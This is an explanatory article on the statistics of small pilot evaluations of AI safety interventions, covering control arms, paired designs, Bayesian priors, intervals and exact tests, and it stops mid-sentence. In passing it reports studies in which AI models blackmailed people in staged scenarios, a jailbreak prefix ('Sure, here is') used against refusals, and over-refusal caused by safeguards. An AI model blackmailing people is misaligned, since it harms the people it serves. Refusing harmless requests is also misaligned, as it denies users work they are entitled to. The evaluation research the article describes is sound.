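# Judging AI Safety Interventions from Small Pilot Evaluations

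## What a pilot of a safety intervention measures

A pilot evaluation of an AI safety intervention is a small first test of a change meant to make an AI system safer. The developer or an outside evaluator runs the system on a few dozen or a few hundred test cases, some with the change and some without it, and counts how often each version does something harmful. Someone then uses those counts to decide whether to adopt the intervention, test it further or drop it. Most of the statistical methods come from older fields that experimented on patients, schoolchildren and plots of land. AI models are easier to test in that an evaluator can give the same model the same case twice, but harder in that the model may answer differently the second time.

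The intervention can be placed almost anywhere in the system. A filter may block a dangerous answer before it reaches the user. A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's messages, may tell the model what to refuse, and its wording can matter a great deal. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared a neutral system prompt with one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use, and counted how often six models acted safely through tools. Depending on the prompt, Claude did so 74% to 95% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 16% to 73% of the time.

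Other interventions change the model itself. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from acting unethically in staged dilemmas, such as when it had a chance to blackmail someone. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to take such chances lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Both versions could be described as "training on good examples", so a pilot result applies to the particular version tested.

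An intervention can also change behaviour it was not meant to affect. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) looks for such changes by giving the same prompts to the model before and after the intervention and searching the answers for systematic differences. The usual side effect of safeguards is over-refusal, or declining harmless requests, which is a drawback to weigh against whatever the safeguard prevents.

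### Why first tests are small

Evaluations are often small partly because they need expert labour. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that specialised benchmarks often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task because high-quality labels are expensive. One of their examples is a set of 510 legal contracts, which law students and attorneys annotated at an estimated cost of $2 million. Judging whether a model's chemistry answer would help someone make a weapon also requires scarce experts.

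Testing agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps with software tools, adds the cost of the runs themselves. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one attempt at replicating a research paper in the PaperBench benchmark costs about $400 in model fees, plus $66 for an AI judge to grade it. Eighty attempts would cost roughly $37,000. Many agent tests are far cheaper. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, less than $2 each on average, but running everything eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000. A team tuning an agent also pays repeatedly because, as *EarlyEval* (2026) notes, it repeats its evaluation after each change to the prompt, the surrounding software or the model. Cutting runs short may be a poor way to save money, since the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found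 that modest limits on computing make models look less capable than they are.

Researchers then have to find cases in which the model misbehaves, a search known as red teaming. For Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a study of blackmail and leaking by AI agents in fictional companies, the researchers kept revising their scenarios until two Claude models behaved harmfully. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, described "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude" (quoted in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*). Sampling was easy once a scenario existed, and each published rate comes from 100 samples. A hundred samples of one scenario are good evidence of how the model behaves in that scenario, but much weaker evidence of how it behaves in others.

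### The average effect

Take a single test case, number i. Write Yᵢ(0) for the outcome if the system meets the case without the intervention, and Yᵢ(1) for the outcome with it, scoring 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. Statisticians call these two numbers potential outcomes. The effect on case i is Yᵢ(0) − Yᵢ(1). (Textbooks usually subtract the other way round, but in this order a reduction in harm comes out positive.) Averaging over n cases gives the average effect:

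average effect = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(0) − Yᵢ(1)] = average of Yᵢ(0) − average of Yᵢ(1)

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) gave the name "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" to the fact that nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit. For example, a pupil who spends the year in a new arithmetic programme does not also spend it in the old one. The right-hand side of the equation avoids this problem because it needs only two averages, which can come from different cases. One is how often harm occurs in cases without the intervention, and the other is how often it occurs in cases with it.

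An intervention's average effect can hide harm that the intervention causes. With yes-or-no outcomes, the average effect equals the share of cases in which the intervention prevents harm minus the share in which it causes harm. Suppose the true rate of harmful responses falls from 20% to 5%. The intervention might prevent harm in 15% of cases and cause none, or it might prevent harm in 20% and cause it in a different 5%. The average effect is 15 percentage points either way, but a developer would want to know if the intervention was causing new harm.

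Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different responses. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, therefore assign each prompt a probability of a harmful (or otherwise notable) response. On this view, an intervention's average effect is the average drop in that probability across prompts. Each trial is one random draw, so it gives only weak evidence of a prompt's probability.

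A pilot's average is taken over a specific population of cases, and red-teamed scenarios are an unusual population. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of samples, in a scenario that researchers had built to provoke blackmail. An intervention's effect may also differ between populations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas resembling their test improved the test score without reducing misalignment on held-out measures.

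### The control arm and random assignment

If a model gives only two harmful responses in 40 trials with a safeguard, that is no evidence that the safeguard works unless we know how many the same model would have given without it, which might also be two in 40. The control arm, a group of trials run without the intervention, provides that number.

A baseline figure from last month is a poor substitute for one measured alongside the intervention. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of a man who takes an aspirin and loses his headache. The man before the pill and the man after it are different experimental units, and the headache might have gone anyway. In an AI evaluation, the provider may have updated the model between the two dates, or the team may have rewritten its scenarios or changed its grader (the person or model that labels the responses). *Principles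 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pinning the model version for the length of a study. It deals with trials on human participants, but the advice applies directly to safety pilots.

When a safeguard consists of added text, the control arm may need filler text in its place, because the safeguard changes the prompt in more than one way. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that a model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer 14.1% of the time, a difference too small to tell from chance. They suggest comparing any deliberate edit with a harmless edit of similar length, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. The problem is somewhat milder for an average effect than for their measure, because changes in opposite directions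 cancel in an average but add up in a count of changed answers. Still, if any extra paragraph at the top of the prompt made a model more cautious, a team whose control arm had no such paragraph would credit the safeguard's wording with an effect that filler could have produced. This matters less if the team only wants fewer harmful responses and doesn't need to know which feature of the prompt reduced them.

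A comparison between two arms can mislead if somebody chooses which cases go into each arm. *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows this with 500 simulated patients and a treatment that makes them worse by about 0.5 units on average. When a "perfect doctor" treats only the patients whom the treatment will not hurt, the treated patients score 2.17 units better than the rest. When the doctor flips a coin to decide whom to treat, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect.

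Evaluators can make the perfect doctor's error without any special knowledge, for instance by testing a safeguard on the scenarios that inspired it and using different scenarios as the control. Holland showed that when the effect is the same for every case, the observed difference equals the average effect plus the difference the two groups would have shown with no intervention. If the model without the safeguard would respond harmfully to 30% of the control scenarios and 10% of the test scenarios, a useless safeguard would appear to cut the rate of harmful responses by 20 percentage points.

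Random assignment makes a case's arm independent of its difficulty. An unlucky draw can still put most of the hard cases in one arm, but the experimenter knows how probable each draw was and can work out how often chance alone would produce a given difference. For this reason, the statistician Ronald Fisher called randomisation a "reasoned basis" for inference.

### Paired designs and separate arms

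In a design with separate arms, each case runs once, either with or without the intervention. In a paired design, each case runs both ways and the analysis uses the difference within each pair, so nobody has to assign cases to arms.

Pairing nearly solves the fundamental problem. Holland discusses a light switch, whose effect we believe we know because we can flick it and look. That belief depends on the lamp behaving the same way whenever we try it, and on the first flick not affecting the result of the second. A fixed model that starts each conversation afresh comes close to meeting both conditions, but an agent that keeps files or memories between runs may not. Outputs are also partly random, and a pair shows only one draw from each of two distributions, so a harmful response without the safeguard and a harmless one with it may be a coincidence.

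The statistical gain comes from removing differences in difficulty between cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the variance of the estimated difference between versions A and B over n shared questions as

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

With separate sets of n questions, the covariance term is zero. When both versions tend to fail on the same questions, the covariance is positive and pairing gives a more precise estimate. If the two variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimate. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) The actual reduction varies. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports that, in tests of image classifiers, pairing reduced the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) by about 40%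 for digitally corrupted images and by less than 10% in the most extreme condition.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing for language models generally, as extra power "for free". That holds when the cases already exist and runs are cheap. But a team limited to 80 agent runs can either test 40 scenarios with and without the intervention, or split 80 scenarios between separate arms and run each once. Pairing means writing fewer scenarios but also covering fewer. Live traffic usually requires separate arms because a real conversation happens only once.

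*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that pairing makes the comparison between two particular systems more precise but doesn't show whether the methods behind them would differ again on another attempt. If a team repeats a training step from scratch, it gets a somewhat different model, which the pilot of the first model did not test.

### A pilot with 80 scenarios

In an invented pilot with separate arms, a team writes 16 templates, each describing a situation in which an AI assistant might do harm, such as a request to send customer records to an unknown address. The team fills in each template five times with different names and details, which makes 80 scenarios. It then randomly assigns eight templates to each arm, keeping all five versions of a template together. Scenarios from the same template tend to produce similar results, so the 40 trials in each arm are less informative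 than 40 independent trials would be. The model responds to each scenario once, and a grader labels the response harmful or not. The team looks at the results three times.

| Trials per arm | Harmful without the safeguard | Harmful with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 40 | 8 | 2 |

At the end the rate of harmful responses is 20% without the safeguard and 5% with it, a raw difference of 15 percentage points.

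### Three decisions and two errors

The team can now adopt the safeguard, run more trials or drop it. If it adopts a safeguard that does nothing, it has acted on a false positive. Users put up with the over-refusal and get no protection in return, and the developer may relax other precautions or stop looking for something better. If the team drops a safeguard that works, it has acted on a false negative, and harm that the safeguard could have prevented continues. This mistake is harder to notice because few teams retest safeguards they have dropped. Running more trials lowers the risk of both errors, but it costs money, and the system meanwhile runs unprotected or stays off the market.

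For a fixed number of trials, lowering the chance of a false positive raises the chance of missing a safeguard that works. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a false positive rate of 0.005 for novel causal claims, ten times stricter than the customary 0.05. A pilot with 40 trials per arm that used this stricter rate would miss many effective safeguards.

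The same two errors arise when a team tests for side effects, and here a false negative means missing a real one. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) tested a safeguard called ProvenanceGuard and found no statistically significant rise in unnecessary interventions over a baseline. The test set held only 34 cases in which the agent was behaving properly, so it may have been too small to detect an increase, as the paper notes.

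A frequentist analysis provides guarantees about the procedure's long-run error rate. If the safeguard did nothing and the team repeated the whole pilot many times, the procedure would wrongly declare success in no more than a chosen share of the repetitions, often 5%. Similarly, a 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true effect in 95% of repetitions. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread this as a 95% probability that the true effect lies inside a particular interval. These guarantees apply to the whole plan, including the rule for when to stop, so a team that looks at its results three times has to allow for that in the plan.

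A Bayesian analysis gives probabilities for the effect itself. The team starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believed about the harm rates before the pilot, and combines it with the data to get a posterior distribution. From the posterior they can calculate the probability that the safeguard reduces harm at all, or by at least ten points, and a 95% credible interval contains the effect with 95% probability. Decision-makers tend to want statements in this form. However, the probabilities hold only given the prior and the assumptions about how the data arose, and after 40 trials per arm two reasonable people with different priors can still reach noticeably different answers.

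## Updating the estimated effect as results arrive

When each outcome is either harmful or harmless, the team can do the Bayesian calculation by hand. It describes its beliefs about each arm's harm rate with a curve called a Beta distribution, and each trial adds 1 to one of the curve's two parameters.

### The Beta-binomial update

Let θ be the unknown probability of a harmful response in one arm. A Beta(a, b) prior gives each possible value of θ between 0 and 1 a density proportional to

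θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1)

The mean of this distribution is a/(a + b), and for a given mean the curve gets narrower as a + b grows. Beta(1, 1), called the uniform prior, is flat, so every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible.

Now suppose that n independent trials produce k harmful responses. Each harmful response has probability θ and each harmless one has probability 1 − θ, so the probability of the whole result is proportional to

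θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n−k)

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density is proportional to the prior density times the probability of the data. Multiplying the two expressions adds their exponents:

θ^(a+k−1) × (1 − θ)^(b+n−k−1)

This has the same form as the prior, so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The team adds the number of harmful responses to a and the number of harmless ones to b. Updating after every trial gives the same posterior as updating once at the end.

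The posterior mean, (a + k)/(a + b + n), is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate k/n, with weights a + b and n. A Beta prior therefore counts for as much as a + b earlier trials, and a + b is called its effective sample size.

### The pilot after 10, 20 and 40 trials

In the pilot with 80 scenarios, both arms start with uniform priors. In the first ten trials without the safeguard, the model gives three harmful responses and seven harmless ones, so the posterior is Beta(4, 8), with a mean of 33%. In ten trials with the safeguard, it gives no harmful responses, so the posterior is Beta(1, 11), with a mean of 8%. The raw rate in that arm is zero, but ten trials are too few to conclude that the safeguard is perfect. The estimated reduction in the rate of harmful responses is 25 percentage points.

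| Trials per arm | Posterior without the safeguard | Posterior with the safeguard | Estimated reduction | Probability of any reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(4, 8) | Beta(1, 11) | 25 points | 0.95 |
| 20 | Beta(6, 16) | Beta(2, 20) | 18 points | 0.95 |
| 40 | Beta(9, 33) | Beta(3, 39) | 14 points | 0.98 |

The estimate falls each time the team checks the results because the later trials showed a smaller difference than the first ten. The team still ends up more confident that the safeguard helps, because the standard deviation of the estimated reduction has fallen from about 15 points to 7.

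The last column is easy to calculate by simulation. Bowyer and colleagues draw a few thousand pairs of rates, one from each posterior, and calculate the share of pairs in which the first rate is higher than the second. For the final posteriors, the exact value is 0.976. All these figures treat the trials in an arm as independent, so they understate the uncertainty in a pilot whose trials share templates.

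### Any benefit and a worthwhile benefit

A 0.976 probability that the safeguard lowers the harm rate gives little information about the size of the reduction, because a drop from 20% to 19.9% counts as much as a drop from 20% to 5%. Nobody would accept much over-refusal for a drop of 0.1 percentage points.

Drug regulators have a standard way to ask the more useful question. In draft guidance, FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration describes success criteria of the form

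Pr(effect > m) > c

where m is the smallest effect that would count as beneficial and c is the probability the sponsor has to reach. The guidance suggests setting m high enough for the benefit to outweigh the product's risks.

In the pilot, the probability is 0.98 for any reduction, about 0.90 for a reduction of more than 5 points and about 0.72 for more than 10. If the team thinks only a 10-point reduction would justify the over-refusal, it has about a 28% chance of adopting an intervention that doesn't achieve one. If it also sets c at 0.975, to match the 2.5% one-sided error rate customary in drug trials, the pilot narrowly passes with m at zero and clearly fails with m at 5 points.

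### How far the prior moves the answer

When both arms have the same Beta(a, b) prior and the same number of trials, the estimated reduction is

raw difference × n / (n + a + b)

The prior pulls the estimate towards zero, which is called shrinkage. Uniform priors multiply the final difference of 15 points by 40/42, which leaves about 14.

Suppose someone on the team starts from Beta(2, 14) in each arm instead. This prior has a mean of 12.5% and an effective sample size of 16, which seems modest for a person who has watched several similar models being tested. The final posteriors are Beta(10, 46) and Beta(4, 52), with means of 18% and 7%. The estimated reductions at the three looks are about 12, 11 and 11 points, compared with 25, 18 and 14 under the uniform priors.

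The formula also shows that the estimated reduction doesn't depend on where the shared prior is centred. Beta(8, 8), with a mean harm rate of 50%, would give the same 11 points. The shrinkage comes from adding the same 16 imaginary trials to each arm, and it decreases as real trials accumulate. If the rates stayed the same, at 20% and 5%, over 160 trials per arm, the two priors would give 14.8 and 13.6 points.

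The probability of any reduction is less sensitive here, dropping from 0.976 to 0.963, but even that would turn a pass into a fail under the 0.975 rule. A team should worry if its decision depends on a choice of prior that reasonable colleagues could disagree about. The FDA asks sponsors to fix the prior before the trial and to report how the results change under other priors.

Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors throughout, so that the results come from the benchmark and not from opinions about the model. They say informative priors can give tighter answers, but only someone who knows the right prior gets the full gain, and an arbitrary choice introduces bias. This argument is good for estimating how often one model fails, but weaker for estimating the effect of a safeguard, because two flat priors on the harm rates imply a prior on the difference that isn't flat or especially cautious.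 Before any data arrive, they give a one-in-four chance that the safeguard raises or lowers the harm rate by more than 50 percentage points, which few people who have tested safeguards believe. The FDA guidance warns that a prior that is vague about one quantity can imply something unintended about another.

### Priors on the effect itself

Using independent priors for the two arms also means treating their harm rates as unrelated, although both arms use the same model on similar scenarios. If a large test showed that the model misbehaves in 2% of trials without the safeguard, hardly anyone would still consider a 50% rate plausible with the safeguard. Under independent priors, though, results from one arm don't change beliefs about the other.

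Analysts can instead place one prior on the baseline rate and another directly on the effect. They often define the effect as a ratio of odds, which keeps both rates between 0 and 1. A sceptical prior on the effect is centred on no effect and gives large effects little probability. The FDA suggests sceptical priors where several closely related drugs have failed, or where a new drug can probably offer only a small improvement on existing treatment. It also notes that these priors are not standard practice in drug development.

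A rough version for the pilot uses normal distributions. Let the prior for the effect have mean zero and standard deviation s. The posterior mean is then

raw difference × s² / (s² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the raw difference, about 7.2 points here. Someone who is 95% sure that the safeguard changes the harm rate by less than 10 points in either direction has s = 5 points. Their estimate is 15 × 0.33, or about 5 points. The probability of any reduction is 0.88, and the probability of a reduction of more than 5 points is roughly one half. The normal approximation is crude with only two harmful responses in one arm, but it is good enough to show that the same 80 trials look strong to one reader and middling to another.

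A prior can also be too sceptical. With s = 5, the prior probability of a reduction of 19 points or more is below one in ten thousand, yet Kutasov and colleagues' training on transcripts with ethical reasoning cut bad behaviour by about that much. A prior with heavier tails would still shrink ordinary results but would shrink a large effect less.

### Priors from the record of earlier interventions

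A team that has tested many safeguards can use its record to decide how sceptical to be of a new result. Suppose its earlier system-prompt safeguards lowered harm by 3 points on average, and their true effects varied around that figure with a standard deviation of 4 points. The spread of the raw pilot results would be larger because it includes chance error. Using that record as the prior, the team would estimate that the new safeguard lowers harm by about 6 points.

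Drug developers already estimate effects by combining a trial's results with data from other studies. According to the FDA, the main analysis of the final-stage trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection, formally included data from an earlier trial of the same product. For two diabetes drugs for children, reviewers also accepted supporting analyses that borrowed data from adults. The disease progresses differently in children, but the reviewers judged the underlying biology similar enough to use the adult data.

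Earlier interventions may not be comparable with the new one. The formal condition is exchangeability, which here means that if someone listed the effects of all the safeguards, old and new, without their names, readers could not tell from the numbers which was which. The condition fails if a team has a specific reason to expect the new safeguard to do better or worse than the old ones, perhaps because it works by a different mechanism. The models, the scenarios and the grader may also have changed. AI systems change much faster than human physiology, so the record goes out of date sooner than it would in medicine. It may also be selective, because people write up successes more carefully than failures. Kutasov and colleagues' two training sets would probably have been listed together in any such record, yet one lowered bad behaviour by 7 points and the other by 19.

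Analysts usually discount old results instead of discarding them. In the simplest method, the power prior, each old trial counts as a fraction of a new one. If a pilot on last quarter's model gave 30 harmful responses in 200 trials without a safeguard, a discount factor of 0.1 turns them into 3 harmful and 17 harmless responses. Adding these to a uniform prior gives Beta(4, 18) for the baseline rate. Without a discount, the old trials would outnumber the new ones by five to one. The FDA describes the same danger in pediatric trials that borrow adult data, which can satisfy the success criterion before any child enrolls and then outweigh the trial's own results.

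A power prior discounts the record by the same amount whatever the new data look like. A mixture prior combines a component built from the record with a vague one, weighted by how probable it is that the record applies. When the new results conflict with the record, weight shifts to the vague component, so the record has less influence on the estimate.

However, this protection is weak in a small pilot. If the record above and a vague prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20 points each start with a weight of one half, the pilot raises the record's weight only to 53%, and the combined estimate is about 9 points. A result of 15 points is fairly surprising under the record, but it is no less surprising under the vague prior, which spreads its probability over a wide range of results. So 40 trials per arm provide almost no evidence about whether the record applies, and the team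 has to judge that from what it knows about the interventions.

Past results can also inform the analysis without any assumption that interventions resemble each other. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) ran six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions, then used the success rates to work out where a new model ranked among the six. They gave the new model's ability a uniform prior and used the earlier results only to learn which questions separated strong models from weak ones. With 20 questions, the most likely rank for each of four test models still had a probability of at least 65%. For a fifth model, DeepSeek-R1, that probability fell below 50% with ten or fewer questions.

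The study measured capability, but the same approach would suit a safety pilot. A harmless response is better evidence for a safeguard if the scenario drew harmful responses from nine in ten earlier models than if it almost never did. The earlier models should still be comparable to the one being tested, since a scenario that is difficult for one family of models may be easy for another.

### A separate posterior for every prompt

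The calculations so far use a single harm rate for each arm. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate rate for each prompt in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, an expanded version of the 2025 work by Longjohn and colleagues. They run each prompt many times, update a separate Beta distribution for it, and combine the posteriors into whatever summary the evaluator wants, such as the average rate, the rate on the worst prompt, or the number of prompts on which the model behaves well more than, say, 95% of the time.

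The refusal study tested GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, such as one for a defamatory article about a US president. Each request included an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here is". The model refused most of the requests almost every time. But there was a 0.9 probability that it refused at least one request less than 2% of the time, which an average refusal rate would hide. An attacker who found that request would nearly always succeed.

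Their pairwise-preference study compared GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano on 80 prompts from MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, with a third model choosing the better answer. On average, each model won about half the time. The posteriors showed that GPT-4o mini was preferred more than 75% of the time on 23 prompts, that GPT-4.1 nano was preferred that often on about 20 others, and that neither won reliably on the rest. A safeguard with an average effect near zero could similarly help on some prompts and do harm on others.

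Kher and colleagues also argue that a single run overstates reliability. In one run, an agent answered 17 of 27 web-research questions correctly, but the most probable number of questions with a success rate above 90% was six. Much of this gap arises because the two counts measure different things. For example, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every question would get about 16 right in one run but have no questions above 90%. The averages are a fairer comparison, at 63% for the single run and 54% for the posterior.

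### Choosing which prompt to run next

Because the posteriors update after every response, an evaluator can use them to decide which prompt would be most informative to run next. Suppose the aim is to count the prompts whose refusal rate is above a threshold. Let γ be the current probability that a given prompt's refusal rate is below it. That prompt contributes γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count, which is 0.25 when γ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when γ is 0.99. The method of Kher and colleagues calculates how much one more response to each prompt is expected to reduce this variance, and runs the prompt with the largest expected reduction.

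They compared the adaptive method with cycling through all the prompts, replaying stored responses 1,000 times. On two agent benchmarks, the adaptive method needed 43–44% fewer responses to reach the same accuracy, and on MT-Bench it needed less than half as many. On JailbreakBench, it saved no responses when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate, but saved 54–84% when it was 80% or lower.

A higher threshold takes many more trials to confirm. Starting from a uniform prior, a model has to refuse a request 58 times in a row before there is a 95% probability that its refusal rate is above 95%, but only 13 times for a threshold of 80%. With the high threshold, nearly every prompt remains uncertain for a long time, so it matters little which prompt is chosen. Safety evaluators usually care about high thresholds, so they may see less of the saving.

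The savings also depend on how accuracy is measured. The main comparison measures how quickly each method approaches the posterior it would reach after using every stored response. After an average of ten responses per prompt, taking turns had about three times the error of the adaptive method on the agent benchmarks by this measure. When error was measured against an estimate that used no prior, taking turns had only 2% more error than the adaptive method on one benchmark and 11% more on the other. The adaptive method reaches the full analysis sooner, but it can't correct any error the prior introduces into that analysis.

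When each prompt has its own posterior, the prior can have an enormous effect on the estimate. Kher and colleagues repeated the analyses with five symmetrical, fairly vague priors. On JailbreakBench, with an average of two responses per prompt, the choice of prior changed the error in the estimated count by 65 to 70 prompts out of 100. Each prompt has its own prior and only a couple of responses to outweigh it, and the resulting errors are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel across prompts.

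Giving each scenario its own uniform prior works poorly in a pilot that runs every scenario once. Each harmful response gives a posterior mean harm rate of 2/3, and each harmless one gives 1/3. With 40 scenarios per arm and observed harm rates of 20% without the safeguard and 5% with it, the average estimates are 40% and 35%. Estimating one shared rate per arm avoids this problem by ignoring differences between scenarios. Hierarchical models are a compromise that estimates how much the scenarios vary.

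When repeating runs is practical, the adaptive method can also compare a system with and without a safeguard. Choosing prompts separately for each version would test the two on different mixtures of prompts, so Kher and colleagues choose the prompt most informative for both together and run both versions on it. In a simulation with 50 prompts and only 25 responses per version, this picked the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for taking the prompts in turn. Choosing prompts separately raised this to 92%, but the two versions almost never received the same number of runs on every prompt.

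## Tests and intervals for a few yes-or-no outcomes

The Beta posterior is exact for any number of independent trials, but evaluation reports more often give an error bar or a p-value from a normal approximation. The approximation relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent outcomes follows a bell curve whatever the outcomes themselves look like. If k of n trials are harmful and p̂ = k/n is the observed rate, the usual 95% confidence interval is

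p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

### Where the normal approximation fails

In the pilot's first ten trials with the safeguard, the model gave no harmful responses. That makes p̂ zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that ten harmless responses prove the safeguard never fails. After 40 trials and two harmful responses, the interval runs from −1.8% to 11.8%, which includes impossible negative rates. The formula estimates the size of the chance error from the observed rate, and that estimate is poor when there are only a handful of events. The formula also puts equal margins on both sides, although an observed rate near zero can be much further below the true rate than above it.

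Intervals of zero width are common when harm is rare. If the true harm rate is 5%, an arm of 40 trials has a 13% chance of producing no harmful responses. The interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate at most 87% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the approximation on simulated benchmarks with independent questions. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1, then simulated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data to estimate the error, also did poorly. The approximation is worst for rates near 0 and 1, where safety results usually lie, so intervals from a 100-question test of rare harm probably miss the true rate more than 7.5% of the time.

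Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the normal approximation is safe. They argue that nobody needs such a cutoff, because better methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large samples.

### Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but calculates the chance error differently. For each candidate rate θ, it works out how much the observed rate would vary if θ were true, and it keeps every θ that satisfies

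|p̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

Solving this gives an interval centred on (k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), roughly the proportion the team would get by adding two harmful and two harmless responses to the data. The limits always stay between 0% and 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. For k observed harmful responses, the upper limit is the harm rate at which k or fewer would have a 2.5% probability, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would have that probability. This guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, but usually makes the interval wider.

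| Method | 8 harmful in 40 | 2 harmful in 40 | 0 harmful in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 7.6% to 32.4% | −1.8% to 11.8% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 10.5% to 34.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% | 0% to 27.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 9.1% to 35.6% | 0.6% to 16.9% | 0% to 30.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals from a uniform prior came close to their nominal coverage at every sample size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals exceeded theirs. They recommend either of the first two methods. Clopper-Pearson still makes sense for someone who needs guaranteed 95% coverage at every possible harm rate, since the other two achieve 95% only on average.

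### Comparing two separate arms

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the safeguard does nothing. The z-test calculates it from a bell curve. In the pilot, 10 of 80 responses were harmful, so if the safeguard does nothing, both arms have a harm rate of about 12.5%. At that rate, the difference between two arms of 40 has a standard error of 7.4 points. The observed difference of 15 points is 2.03 standard errors from zero, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.043.

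Fisher's exact test holds the total fixed at ten harmful responses and calculates, without a bell curve, how often a random division of the 80 trials would split them at least as unevenly as eight to two. The resulting p-value is 0.087, so a team using the customary threshold of 0.05 would declare success with the bell-curve test but not with Fisher's.

The two results differ so much because ten harmful responses can split in only a few ways. Under Fisher's test, the p-value is 0.014 for a nine-to-one split and 0.087 for the next possible split, eight to two, with nothing in between. To keep its false positive rate below 5%, the test can reject only at nine to one or ten to zero, so its actual rate with ten harmful responses is 1.4%. This is why statisticians call exact tests conservative. The z-test also rejects at eight to two, so its false positive rate with ten harmful responses is 8.7%.

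The total would vary if the team repeated the pilot. If the true harm rate were 12.5% in both arms, the z-test would wrongly find a difference in about 6% of repetitions, and Fisher's test in about 2%. So the z-test is slightly too lenient here, and Fisher's test is much too strict. The mid-p value is a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.051.

Bowyer and colleagues cite Patricia Altham's result that the one-sided p-value from Fisher's test equals the Bayesian posterior probability that the safeguard doesn't help, when the priors are tilted as far as possible against the safeguard. In the pilot, the probability that the safeguard reduces harm is 0.956 under those priors, compared with 0.976 under uniform priors.

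A team learns more from an interval for the difference than from either p-value. The normal approximation gives 1 to 29 percentage points. Robert Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson limits of the two arms, gives 0.1 to 30 points. The safeguard might be nearly useless or remove most of the harm, and the shared templates make the real uncertainty even greater. The team should choose its test before the pilot, because picking the better-looking p-value afterwards raises the false positive rate.

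### McNemar's test for paired runs

If the team had run each of 40 scenarios both with and without the safeguard, Fisher's test would be wrong because it assumes the two arms are independent. McNemar's test applies instead, and it uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ. Let b be the number of scenarios that were harmful only without the safeguard, and c the number that were harmful only with it. If the safeguard does nothing, each of these pairs is equally likely to go either way, so the exact p-value comes from a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability 1/2.

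The totals of eight and two no longer determine the result:

| Scenarios harmful both times | Harmful only without (b) | Harmful only with (c) | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |

Readers can't do this calculation if a team publishes only the two totals. The count c also matters on its own because it may include harm that the safeguard caused.

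The textbook version of McNemar's test also relies on a normal approximation, comparing (b − c)²/(b + c) with a chi-squared distribution. When six pairs differ in one direction and none in the other, it gives a p-value of 0.014, less than half the exact value of 0.031. Intervals have a similar problem. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired evaluations with small samples, every non-Bayesian interval they tried contained the true difference less often than its stated confidence level.

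### When a test finds no harm

Suppose the safeguard arm had produced no harmful responses in 40 trials. If the true rate is θ, the probability of that result is (1 − θ)⁴⁰. This equals 5% when θ is 7.2%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 7%. For n trials, the same calculation gives

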